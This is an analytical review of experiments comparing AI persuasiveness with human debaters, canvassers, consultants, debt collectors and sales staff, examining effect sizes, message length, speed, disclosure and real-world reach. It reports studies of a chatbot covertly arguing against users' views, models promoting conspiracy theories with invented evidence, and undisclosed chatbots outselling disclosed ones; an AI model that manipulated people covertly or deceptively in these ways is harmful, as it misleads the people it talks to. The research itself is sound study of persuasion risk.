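People in the same class differed little in how far they moved opinion, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points pooled across the classes. The estimate for elite debaters alone was zero, but the team used 0.7 instead to be cautious. At that value, a debater more persuasive than 97 percent of the others would move opinion only about 1.3 points further than the average debater. AI's lead over the average debater was several times that.

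Percentiles can make a small advantage look very large when debaters differ so little in persuasiveness. An AI that moved people one point further than the average debater would rank above about 92 percent of debaters, and one that moved them two points further would rank above more than 99 percent. In this kind of test, the lead in points is more informative than the percentile ranking that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

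The small spread also suggests that the tournament did more than find talented people. If laypeople's skill had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a tournament that perfectly identified the best tenth would select people about 1.2 points better than average. The selected laypeople were 2.5 points better than the random ones. Their practice and higher pay may explain the rest of the difference, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out selection alone.

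The conversations were too short to show that people hardly differ in persuasive skill. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words, so a debater's seven replies in a typical conversation came to fewer than 400 words. That gives a brilliant persuader little chance to do much better than a competent one. A canvasser who is good at choosing whom to approach, or a negotiator who builds trust over months, could not use that skill here.

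Even so, the gap between laypeople and experts is much smaller here than in agent tests. An untrained adult moved opinion by 4.7 points, more than half the effect of a champion debater, who moved it by about 8.3. Most untrained adults would fail a programming task that takes a professional eight hours. Changing the human baseline from laypeople to experts should therefore matter more for agency than for persuasion, at least in short chats like these.

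### Coaching the debaters

People can sometimes learn from a machine that beats them, as board game players have. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, including how far each one had moved the persuadee. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

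The debaters' messages became 19 percent longer, and the number of checkable claims per conversation rose by 54 percent, from about 3 to about 4.6. But their persuasive effect increased by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. A longer course might do more, since eight hours is a short time to change habits built up over nine years of debating.

### Slowing the AI down

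The other part of the second experiment changed the AI instead. An uncoached debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The team created a constrained version that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and averaged about 51 words per reply.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The team therefore gave each model a new target every day:

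*new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)*

Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 halfway through the experiment. The model's new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51. This method matches only the average length, so individual AI messages could still be longer than a debater's.

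When the AI was constrained, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In a direct comparison, the unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained AI.

Linch describes this experiment as adding boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides matched. That describes the design fairly, but the handicap had a much larger effect than the boost. Coaching the humans shifted the comparison by at most one point, which was not statistically significant, while limiting the AI's message length shifted it by more than four. The limit was slightly strict because the team based it on the debaters' messages before coaching, and coached debaters wrote longer ones. At similar lengths, the AI was about as persuasive as the best-prepared people in the study, so its lead without the limit came from writing far more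 words.

### Facts, or just more of them

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the extra words helped because they contained more information. An automated system counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained AI about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 went with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was no longer significant.

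Persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. With the limit in place, their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven points.

But the coached debaters don't fit the pattern well. They were as persuasive as the constrained AI, even though they made about 4.6 claims per conversation and the AI made about 12. Either their claims were better chosen, or something else they did was persuasive. The 89 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from comparing a small number of group averages. The team did not vary the number of claims separately from message length, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the claims from the effects of everything else that comes with a longer message.

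The limit also led persuadees to rate the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like, which may have made it less persuasive for a reason unrelated to information. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. If persuadees in the slowed-down chats were more likely to think they had a human partner, they may have resisted more. The change in human-likeness was modest, so this probably explains only part of the four-point drop. Counting how often persuadees argued back in each condition would help test this explanation.

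A claim that can be checked can still be false. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated the models that promoted a conspiracy as more informative than those that debunked one. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. An AI that is free to invent evidence may therefore have an advantage over a person who would hesitate to do so, and part of that advantage would come from the rules of the test rather than from skill.

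### Whether speed is part of the skill

AI's lead was 4.6 points over the elite debaters and zero over the coached debaters. The first result is the right one to use if the comparison is meant to count speed as part of persuasive skill, and the second is right if it is meant to treat speed as an unequal condition.

The AI's speed should count when the question is whether a chatbot would be more effective than a paid human in a text conversation, because a campaign that used the AI would not slow it down. The constrained version is better evidence of whether the AI understands people better or chooses better arguments. It suggests that the AI's judgement was about as good as a well-prepared debater's.

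Persuasion tests and agency tests should treat speed the same way if their results are to be compared, but they don't. In the software tests by Kwa and colleagues, an agent that finishes an eight-hour job in ten minutes gets the same pass as one that takes all day. The human professionals also have hours to work, so slow typing is unlikely to make them fail. In a persuasion chat, the other person stays for a limited time, so a faster writer can say more. Speed therefore raises AI's persuasion score but not its success rate as an agent. This difference could account for some of the apparent gap between the two skills.

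Having to type also slows people down more than most real persuasion does. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech. Letting them paste in paragraphs from their research would show how much of AI's lead depends on typing speed, and would be closer to how a campaign office answers messages. The canvassers had a further disadvantage because their experience was in talking to people, not writing to them. They may have learned to read faces and tones of voice over ten thousand conversations, but in a text chat they couldn't see or hear the other person.

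Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech or face to face, but cite earlier research that found only a small benefit from using video instead of text for political messages, and no benefit from adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations. Those findings make it less likely that warmth or rapport would eliminate the AI's lead, but they are not about speed. In a spoken conversation, an AI would need about two minutes to say the 294 words that it can deliver instantly in text, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. Speech would therefore impose much of the limit that made the AI and the coached debaters equally persuasive. A spoken version of the experiment would probably show a smaller lead for AI, though these results don't show how much smaller.

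### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations, because moving a slider on a screen costs participants no money and research by several members of the same team had found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

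The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The team chose the charity because these canvassers knew how to raise money for it. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

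Compared with the control chat, Claude increased the average donation by 17.2 pence (11.3 to 23.1) and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). The paper describes Claude as nearly three times as effective (17.2 divided by 6.4). That ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been close to zero or twice the estimate. The difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1) is more certain. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

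Persuadees rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about why the conversation might have led them to give. The questions covered seven possible reasons, and Claude had been instructed to use only one of them. The biggest difference was in whether the conversation had helped people form a plan for giving. This uniformity may partly reflect a general liking for the partner, because people who have just decided to donate may view the whole conversation more favourably.

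Linch objects that the paper substantially overstates this result, because gifts of less than a pound may not reveal much about larger ones. The firm's own record supports the objection, since its donors to Save the Children gave about £36.50 each on average, and persuading a stranger to give that much may require skills that a £1 decision does not. But Claude and the canvassers worked with the same £1, and the persuadees gave real money. The experiment is good evidence that AI's lead is not confined to stated opinions, but weak evidence that Claude would raise more than the canvassers on a real campaign. It also had no lay persuaders, so we can't calculate how much a weaker human baseline would have added to the lead.

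### Strangers, and how long the effects last

Every persuader in the study spoke to a stranger, once for each issue. This is a fair test of canvassers, who also talk to strangers in their work, and they were still 5.9 points behind. It is not a fair test of persuasion between people who know each other, and much human influence depends on being a friend, a colleague or a doctor.

Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for a persuasion experiment may not hold their views very strongly. This should make them easier for both humans and the AI to persuade, so it casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on which persuader did best. Using volunteers could still favour the AI if they patiently read 294-word replies that other people would skip.

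The attitude effects in the tables come from ratings that persuadees gave straight after the conversation. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the reduction persisted two months later. That experiment had no human persuaders, however, so it cannot show whether AI's lead over people lasts as long as the change of mind. If the lead comes mainly from the amount of information AI provides, it could shrink as people forget the details, even if they keep some of their new opinion.

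## Persuasion measured against consultants, debaters, salespeople and debt collectors

In the 2026 experiment, the champion debaters and canvassers had to persuade strangers by typing, which is not how they usually work. Other studies have compared AI with professionals in formats ranging from a single paragraph of political argument to a year of phone calls about an unpaid debt. Their results vary much more than those of the text conversations. AI did at least as well as political consultants and about as well as experienced debaters, but it recovered clearly less money than human debt collectors.

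### Political consultants

For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight consultants from American political consulting firms. The consultants and GPT-4 wrote messages for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. The consultants could write up to 200 words. The researchers told GPT-4 to write about 187, the average length of the consultants' messages.

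In late 2023, 4,955 Americans took part in the experiment, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. Each reader saw one message on each topic, all from the same kind of author, then answered questions about how far they supported the statement. A control group answered the questions without reading anything. Some of GPT-4's messages imitated a partisan Democrat or Republican, but this made little difference overall, so its plain messages give the simplest comparison. The plain messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' messages when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points further when arguing against one. The team had not registered this comparison in advance.

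All eight consultants were Democrats, and half of their messages had to argue for positions associated with the political right. The table shows GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in percentage points, separately for each half.

| Topic | Left-leaning message | Right-leaning message |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Rigged elections | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Deportations | −0.1 | 3.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 4.6 |

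None of the differences in the left-leaning column is statistically significant. GPT-4 was therefore about as persuasive as the consultants when they argued for their own side, and most of its overall lead came from right-leaning positions, which the consultants probably didn't hold. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages and found that these were about as long as the others. But length is a weak measure of effort, and Republican consultants, whom the team had trouble recruiting, might have written better right-leaning messages.

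The sample of consultants is also tiny. Three messages represented the profession on each side of each topic, so one poor message made up a third of the baseline for that side. Almost 5,000 readers are enough to measure fairly precisely how persuasive those 18 messages were, but not how persuasive consultants are in general. Consultants also tend to write slogans or speeches, often in teams and over weeks or months, so one consultant's unaided paragraph is a weaker baseline than their firm's work would be.

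Readers could not reliably tell whether a consultant or an AI had written a message. Those who read only the consultants' messages attributed them to an AI 25 percent of the time, so any prejudice against machines probably affected responses to both. This was not true of the phone calls described below.

### Experienced debaters

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Each debate had six turns. Five raters judged an anonymised version of every debate, naming a winner and scoring both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

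The model won 51.2 percent of the time, presumably 256 of the raters' 500 individual verdicts, since 51.2 percent can't be a share of 100 debates. Even if all 500 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about four points either way, so the result is effectively a draw. The model generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity and confidence, and about the same on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality.

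The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score, but its exact rank means little. If the debates were shared out equally, each person took part in five and the model in 100. Luck largely evens out over 100 debates but not over five, so even if all 21 debaters were equally good, some people would score well above the model and others well below it.

Winning a debate is also different from changing someone's mind. Judges decide which speaker did better, and fair judges can choose a side they disagree with. A persuasive effect is the difference between listeners' views and what those views would otherwise have been. Suppose one rater's agreement with a motion rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 during a debate, and another's rises from 45 to 80. If both say the proposer won, the proposer has two wins, although the second rater moved almost nine times as far as the first.

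Debates can also hide persuasive skill because the audience hears both sides. Two excellent speakers may cancel each other out and leave the audience's views unchanged. In the persuasion experiments, each persuadee hears from only one persuader.

The two outcomes do tend to go together. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own views usually shifted toward the side they had named as the winner, whether that side was the model or a person. A strong case could have caused both the shift and the verdict, or raters might have been more inclined to name a side the winner after it had changed their minds. In either case, a win rate of 51.2 percent can't be converted into points on an attitude scale, so it doesn't contradict the 4.6-point lead that AI had over elite debaters in the 2026 conversations.

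### Debt collectors

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls from a large Chinese online lender to borrowers who had missed a payment. Unlike agreeing with a debate motion, repaying a debt costs people money. The debts became overdue between April 2021 and late 2022, and the researchers followed each one for at least a year.

The AI caller recognised speech, sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories, such as "unable to pay" or "has already paid", and replied from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. It was not a modern language model. The human callers had templates but could depart from them, and part of their pay depended on how much they collected.

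The company randomly assigned some of its larger debts either to human callers throughout or to the AI for four days and then to human callers. This experiment tested only a brief period of AI calls, but the company's own rules made a longer comparison possible. Debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal outstanding stayed with the AI, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing borrowers just below and just above 300 yuan because they should be very similar.

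The measure was the percentage of the overdue payment collected, with a discount for money that arrived later. The table shows how far AI fell short of human callers, in percentage points. A dash marks a figure not given separately in the comparison's main results.

| Days overdue | AI for four days, then people | AI throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | – |
| 10 | 2 | – |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
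| 360 | 0.7 | 5 |

Some debts just above 300 yuan also started with the AI, so the early figure in the last column doesn't strictly compare AI with people. The later gaps are easier to interpret. People closed most of the gap within days of taking over, but a small shortfall remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

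Choi and colleagues tested several explanations for the AI's weak start. Human callers rang borrowers 29 percent more often on the first day of calls, but the shorter gaps between their calls explained only about 1.7 points of an 8.8-point difference. Human callers were also more willing to ring borrowers' parents and colleagues. After April 2022, the company stopped both human and AI callers from doing this in the first days of calls, but the AI still trailed by 9.4 points on day four.

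Promises seem to have mattered more. In the first call a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a person to get a promise to pay. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also 20 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who made one to a person. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this pattern fits the paper's suggestion that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

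Comparing the AI with less experienced callers would hardly have changed this result. Some debts started with junior callers, who had been at the company for four months or less. On the first day, they collected 1.1 points less than senior callers, a gap of about 4 percent that soon disappeared. The AI's shortfall that day was eight times as large.

Other experiments in loan collection had the opposite result. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI collected 49 to 94 percent more than human workers when the emotion in its voice suited the situation. The company did not disclose that the caller was an AI, whereas borrowers in the study by Choi and colleagues could easily tell they were talking to one. This could explain much of the difference in results, although the two AI systems may have differed in other ways.

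### One chatbot and two groups of sales staff

A sales experiment published three years before ChatGPT is the clearest example of how one system can compare differently with two human baselines. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a highly structured call offering a loan renewal, from either a chatbot or a human worker.

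When customers did not know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot was as effective as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced ones. A company that tested it only against new staff would have concluded that machines were far better at selling than people, even though the chatbot only matched proficient workers.

The experiment also varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a chatbot. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the publisher's press release, lists the options: never, at the start, after the conversation or after the purchase. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent. If proficient workers made 100 sales, this implies roughly the following:

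- the undisclosed chatbot would make 100
- inexperienced workers would make 25
- the disclosed chatbot would make 20

Telling customers that they were talking to a chatbot therefore lowered its performance from the level of the proficient staff to slightly below that of the beginners. Customers who knew were curt and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its ability had not changed. The effect was smaller when the disclosure came later or when customers had used AI before.

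Experience mattered far more among these sales staff than among the debt collectors, since junior collectors did almost as well as senior ones. The two studies may have defined experience differently. Still, the contrast suggests that researchers can't predict how much a more skilled human baseline will change a result, even when two jobs both consist of persuading borrowers by phone.

### Newer tests of selling and negotiation

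The closest recent equivalent is *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a study run on shopping and travel websites between May and September 2026. It tested Javo, a language model further trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Twenty of the websites already had staff who answered customers in a live chat. The software randomly offered visitors a chat with either these staff or Javo, which introduced itself as an AI. The 59 sales associates had typically been in the job about two years.

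Among visitors who sent a message, 11.26 percent of those who chatted with Javo and 11.20 percent of those who chatted with human staff went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead. The confidence interval runs from Javo doing 5 percent worse to 6 percent better, so this is a fairly precise tie. But Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, and the study was not preregistered and had no independent statistical review. The two chat windows also looked different before the first message, so they may have attracted different customers.

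The tie with human staff applies to Javo, a specially trained AI salesperson, rather than to language models in general. Across all 100 websites in the study, Javo's success rate among people who started a chat was 21.6 percent higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same tools and chat window. If Javo's advantage was similar on the 20 staffed websites, GPT-5.2 would have succeeded with about 9.3 percent of customers there, a lower rate than the human staff achieved.

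Disclosure can't have reduced Javo's sales as much as it reduced the chatbot's in 2019. If it had cut them by 79.7 percent, Javo would have sold to more than half of its customers by hiding what it was, which is hard to believe. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that Javo's customers had come to a shop and started the conversation themselves, while those in the earlier study received an unexpected phone call. People had also had several more years to get used to chatbots.

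Experience again made a difference when Tannenbaum tested people and models on simulated customers. The test used a benchmark from *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model plays the customer and software scores the sale out of 10. Salespeople with one to three years' experience scored 6.13, and those with at least five years scored 6.88. The best general-purpose model scored 6.21, about level with the less experienced group. Javo scored 7.01, slightly above the more experienced group.

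Su and colleagues compared models with human salespeople in Chinese. The best models scored 6.74 and the salespeople 6.33, but the salespeople had only junior to intermediate experience, and the researchers warn against reading the result as parity with experts. The use of simulated customers is a further weakness. When the researchers changed which model played the customer in English, the 15 AI sellers' new scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with their old ones, so a good score may partly reflect skill at persuading one particular model.

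In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) compared human sales staff with a telephone agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seven evaluators scored recorded calls without knowing whether the seller was a person. The agent matched the human staff at introducing itself and describing the product, but it was worse at handling objections and steering the customer toward a sale, partly because its instructions emphasised politeness so much that it kept giving way. Better instructions and a little extra training raised its scores in the weak areas by about 20 percent, though it remained slightly behind the staff in the hardest scenario. The customers followed scripts, so the test did not measure real sales.

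Giving way is a problem in negotiation too. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to concede too much compared with human negotiators. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5 did well against students who had just completed a negotiation course at an American business school, in an experiment by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*. The students bargained with it over the price of a property in 89 sessions and over a job offer in 55. The score was the negotiator's share of the gain from making a deal:

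*share = own gain over having no deal ÷ both sides' total gain over having no deal*

GPT-5 matched or exceeded the students, who were trained but were not professional negotiators. The exercise was realistic, but it had only six rounds of text messages with a stranger, so it was much closer to the persuasion experiments than to a company's negotiations over a major contract.

### The results and the age of the models

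| Human baseline | Format | Outcome | AI system | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political consultants | One short message | Reader's opinion | GPT-4, tested in 2023 | Level on the consultants' own side, ahead on the other |
| Experienced debaters | Six-turn debate | Raters' verdict | Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 | Level |
| Debt collectors | Repeated phone calls | Money repaid | Scripted caller, 2021–2022 | Behind |
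| Proficient sales staff | One structured phone call | Purchases | Chatbot, 2019 study | Level if undisclosed |
| Inexperienced sales staff | One structured phone call | Purchases | Chatbot, 2019 study | Four times as effective if undisclosed |
| Website sales staff | Live text chat | Purchases, bookings and leads | Javo, 2026 | Level |
| Telesales staff | Phone call with a scripted customer | Evaluators' scores | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 study | Level on routine parts, behind on objections |
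| Trained business students | Text negotiation | Share of the gain | GPT-5, 2026 study | Level or ahead |

The age of the system probably matters most in the debt collection comparison. The AI caller ended the conversation when it couldn't fit an answer into one of its categories, whereas a current voice model could respond to almost anything. Upgrades during 2021 had already raised the amount it collected in the first five days by 3 points, compared with an overall shortfall of about 12 points. But a better model would not necessarily make borrowers feel more bound by a promise to a machine. Repeating the experiment with a current model, and telling only some borrowers that it was an AI, would show how much of the shortfall came from each cause.

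Newer models might also explain why AI beat debaters and canvassers in 2026 but only matched consultants and debaters in earlier studies. In the consultant study, however, the tie could have come from equal message length rather than a weaker model. GPT-4's messages were as long as the consultants', and the 2026 AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

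The newest systems don't always have the best results. The chatbot in the 2019 study is the oldest in the table, but it matched proficient staff because the call was highly structured and customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Flash is far more capable, but its customers were sceptical and frustrated, and it trailed the human staff.

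## Persuasion judged as a complete job outside the laboratory

The debt collectors, canvassers and sales staff in these comparisons all dealt with people someone else had found. Tests of AI agents allow less help and usually give no credit for an unfinished job. By a similar standard, an AI persuader would have to find an audience, hold its attention and produce a lasting result by itself. It could persuade everyone it talked to and still fail because too few people wanted to talk to it.

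### The steps of a fundraising drive

The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much of the job a persuasion study can leave out. The table lists the main steps of a fundraising drive and who carried out each one.

| Step | Who did it in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Choose a cause and a way to appeal for it | The researchers, who told the AI to stress what each donation achieves |
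| Find people to ask | Prolific, the recruitment site |
| Get them to start talking | The researchers, who paid them about £12 an hour |
| Hold their attention | Mostly the AI, though the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check |
| Make the case | The AI |
| Collect the money | The researchers, who supplied the £1 and asked how much of it to give |
| Keep people giving | Nobody, and about 4.5 months later there was no detectable effect on a new donation |

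The AI does seem able to hold people's attention once a conversation has started. In an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could collect a fixed fee after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI also has sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions, though these participants had also signed up for a study.

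The canvassers in the donation experiment got the same help as the AI. Canvassers don't normally run a whole drive alone, so the right human baseline for the complete job is a fundraising firm.

Several of the missing steps, such as managing a budget or getting an account approved by a messaging service, are agent tasks. An AI could fail at them and still be an excellent persuader. If AI does worse when researchers judge persuasion as a complete job, part of the reason may be that the test also measures agency.

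### Seventy-three conversations from 8,253 people

Researchers at Yale had trouble finding an audience for a political AI chatbot. They advertised on Facebook, offering a dollar to anyone who would chat with an AI about politics. About 8,000 people saw the offer, and 73 had a conversation of at least two turns. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) gives these figures in a Chinese-language summary of a feature on AI persuasion that *Science* published in August 2026.

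The figure comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which appeared more than a year before the feature. Using an idea from the political scientist John Zaller, they divided persuasion into two steps: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most AI experiments test only acceptance.

The team tested acceptance with two experiments on Prolific. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration policy changed opinions about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

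The team tested the first step by trying to recruit people for conversations in three ways. The table counts a conversation if the person wrote at least one message. The last column assumes each conversation would be as persuasive as those in the experiments.

| Recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, through an advertisement on Meta's platforms | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
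| Paid $1, through a similar advertisement | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid, through Prolific | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The paid advertisement reached 8,253 users. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two, which is 0.9 percent. The total effect of such a campaign is a product:

*people persuaded = people contacted × share who have a conversation × share of those persuaded*

Chen and colleagues assumed that conversations would win lasting support from a net 5 percent of people, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in their first experiment. On that assumption, the 73 conversations persuaded about four people, and an AI twice as persuasive would have persuaded about seven. At the 5 percent rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

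In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people about 1.9 times as far as professional canvassers did (12.8 points compared with 6.9). By the same formula, canvassers would have the larger total effect on the same list of names if they could get more than 1.9 times as many people to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

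But the take-up figure doesn't show whether AI is worse than people at finding an audience. The AI had no part in recruiting anyone, so the figure measures the appeal of an advertisement. There is also no human baseline, because nobody offered a similar group a dollar to chat with a person.

### How the cost comparison can reverse

Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional video advertising costs $100 per person persuaded and the chatbot $48 to $74. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites this comparison as a sign that AI has made persuasion very cheap, at least in theory. The comparison depends heavily on one cautious assumption.

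People in an experiment watch an advertisement more carefully than they would at home. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of its effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The team used the lowest:

*cost per person persuaded = cost per view ÷ (effect in the experiment × share that survives)*

*$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100*

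With the median answer of 14 percent, the cost falls to about $7, making advertising roughly seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. The chatbot's estimate also has no such discount. The paper acknowledges that this may make the chatbot look better than it is, since people on Prolific engaged with it more willingly than those who came from Meta. Its figures are therefore weak evidence that AI persuades people more cheaply.

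### When the audience is already there

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon expects these barriers to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including for good causes such as helping people quit smoking.

A chatbot that people already use has less trouble getting attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

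- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

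The covert chatbot had access to its users for eight weeks, but it could try to persuade them only when the policy came up. Even with that access, its effect was small, perhaps because the policy rarely came up or because hidden arguments are less persuasive than open ones. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

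However, some users begin political conversations themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans are asking AI for election information and that chatbots have recommended candidates. These voters have already chosen the subject and are paying attention, so Kalla's result for covert persuasion may understate a biased chatbot's potential influence on them. But someone who asks for advice may also be undecided, and influencing an undecided voter is different from changing an existing opinion.

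The evidence on Simon's other barrier, existing views, is mixed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of people who at first opposed the policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various classes of human persuader. Initial disagreement was clearly not an absolute barrier. But most of the change was temporary. AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then, so existing views seem to hinder every persuader, not just AI.

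### Forethought's four levels

Forethought, a research organisation, published a broader assessment in October 2026. Its author, Linch, counts many kinds of social influence as persuasion, including building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies. The assessment sorts persuasive ability into four rough levels:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales
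- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion
- genuinely superhuman, meaning clearly better than the best humans in several important ways

Linch's best guess is that AI in September 2026 was between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. The experiments alone would suggest a higher level, but AI persuasion seems less common and less influential in the world than one would expect if AI were as persuasive as professionals. Linch gives this impression more weight than the experiments, which are few and contrived, but is moderately uncertain.

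Discounting the experiments is reasonable when persuasion is defined so broadly. A 14-minute text chat doesn't test whether an AI could build a movement or keep a client for ten years. A single level for persuasion also hides a lot of variation, since AI could be well above the median professional in text conversations and far below in long relationships.

The assessment is weak because it uses impact to judge ability. A skilled persuader will have little impact if few organisations employ them or if platforms block them. The human levels are also hard to tell apart by impact. A typical adult who set out to change an election result would almost certainly achieve nothing measurable, and one typical canvasser would not do much better. Chen and colleagues point out that even whole campaigns often have minimal effects on voters. The small impact of AI therefore cannot place it below human professionals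 unless their impact is measured under the same conditions.

According to Huxiu, Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, told *Science* that humans may already be close to the limit of how far anyone can persuade them. If so, even an AI far more skilled than Clinton might not have much more effect on a given listener.

### The search for effects in the 2026 elections

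Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that AI's superiority in experiments does not carry over to the real world. The argument covers only political and social media persuasion, and most of the evidence comes from the American midterm elections that month.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who accounted for about 90 percent of this spending, lost heavily. Their loss is weak evidence about AI's persuasive skill, because parties lose elections for many reasons and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. An AI-generated video also differs from an AI that converses with people.

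Tadepalli also looked for a late swing that polls would have missed. If AI messages had been changing minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A simple calculation shows why this test could not detect much. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its AI text messages. Suppose that a party texted every voter, got the same response rate, and moved those who replied by the 21 points that Kalla found for one open conversation:

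*0.017 × 21 = 0.36 percentage points*

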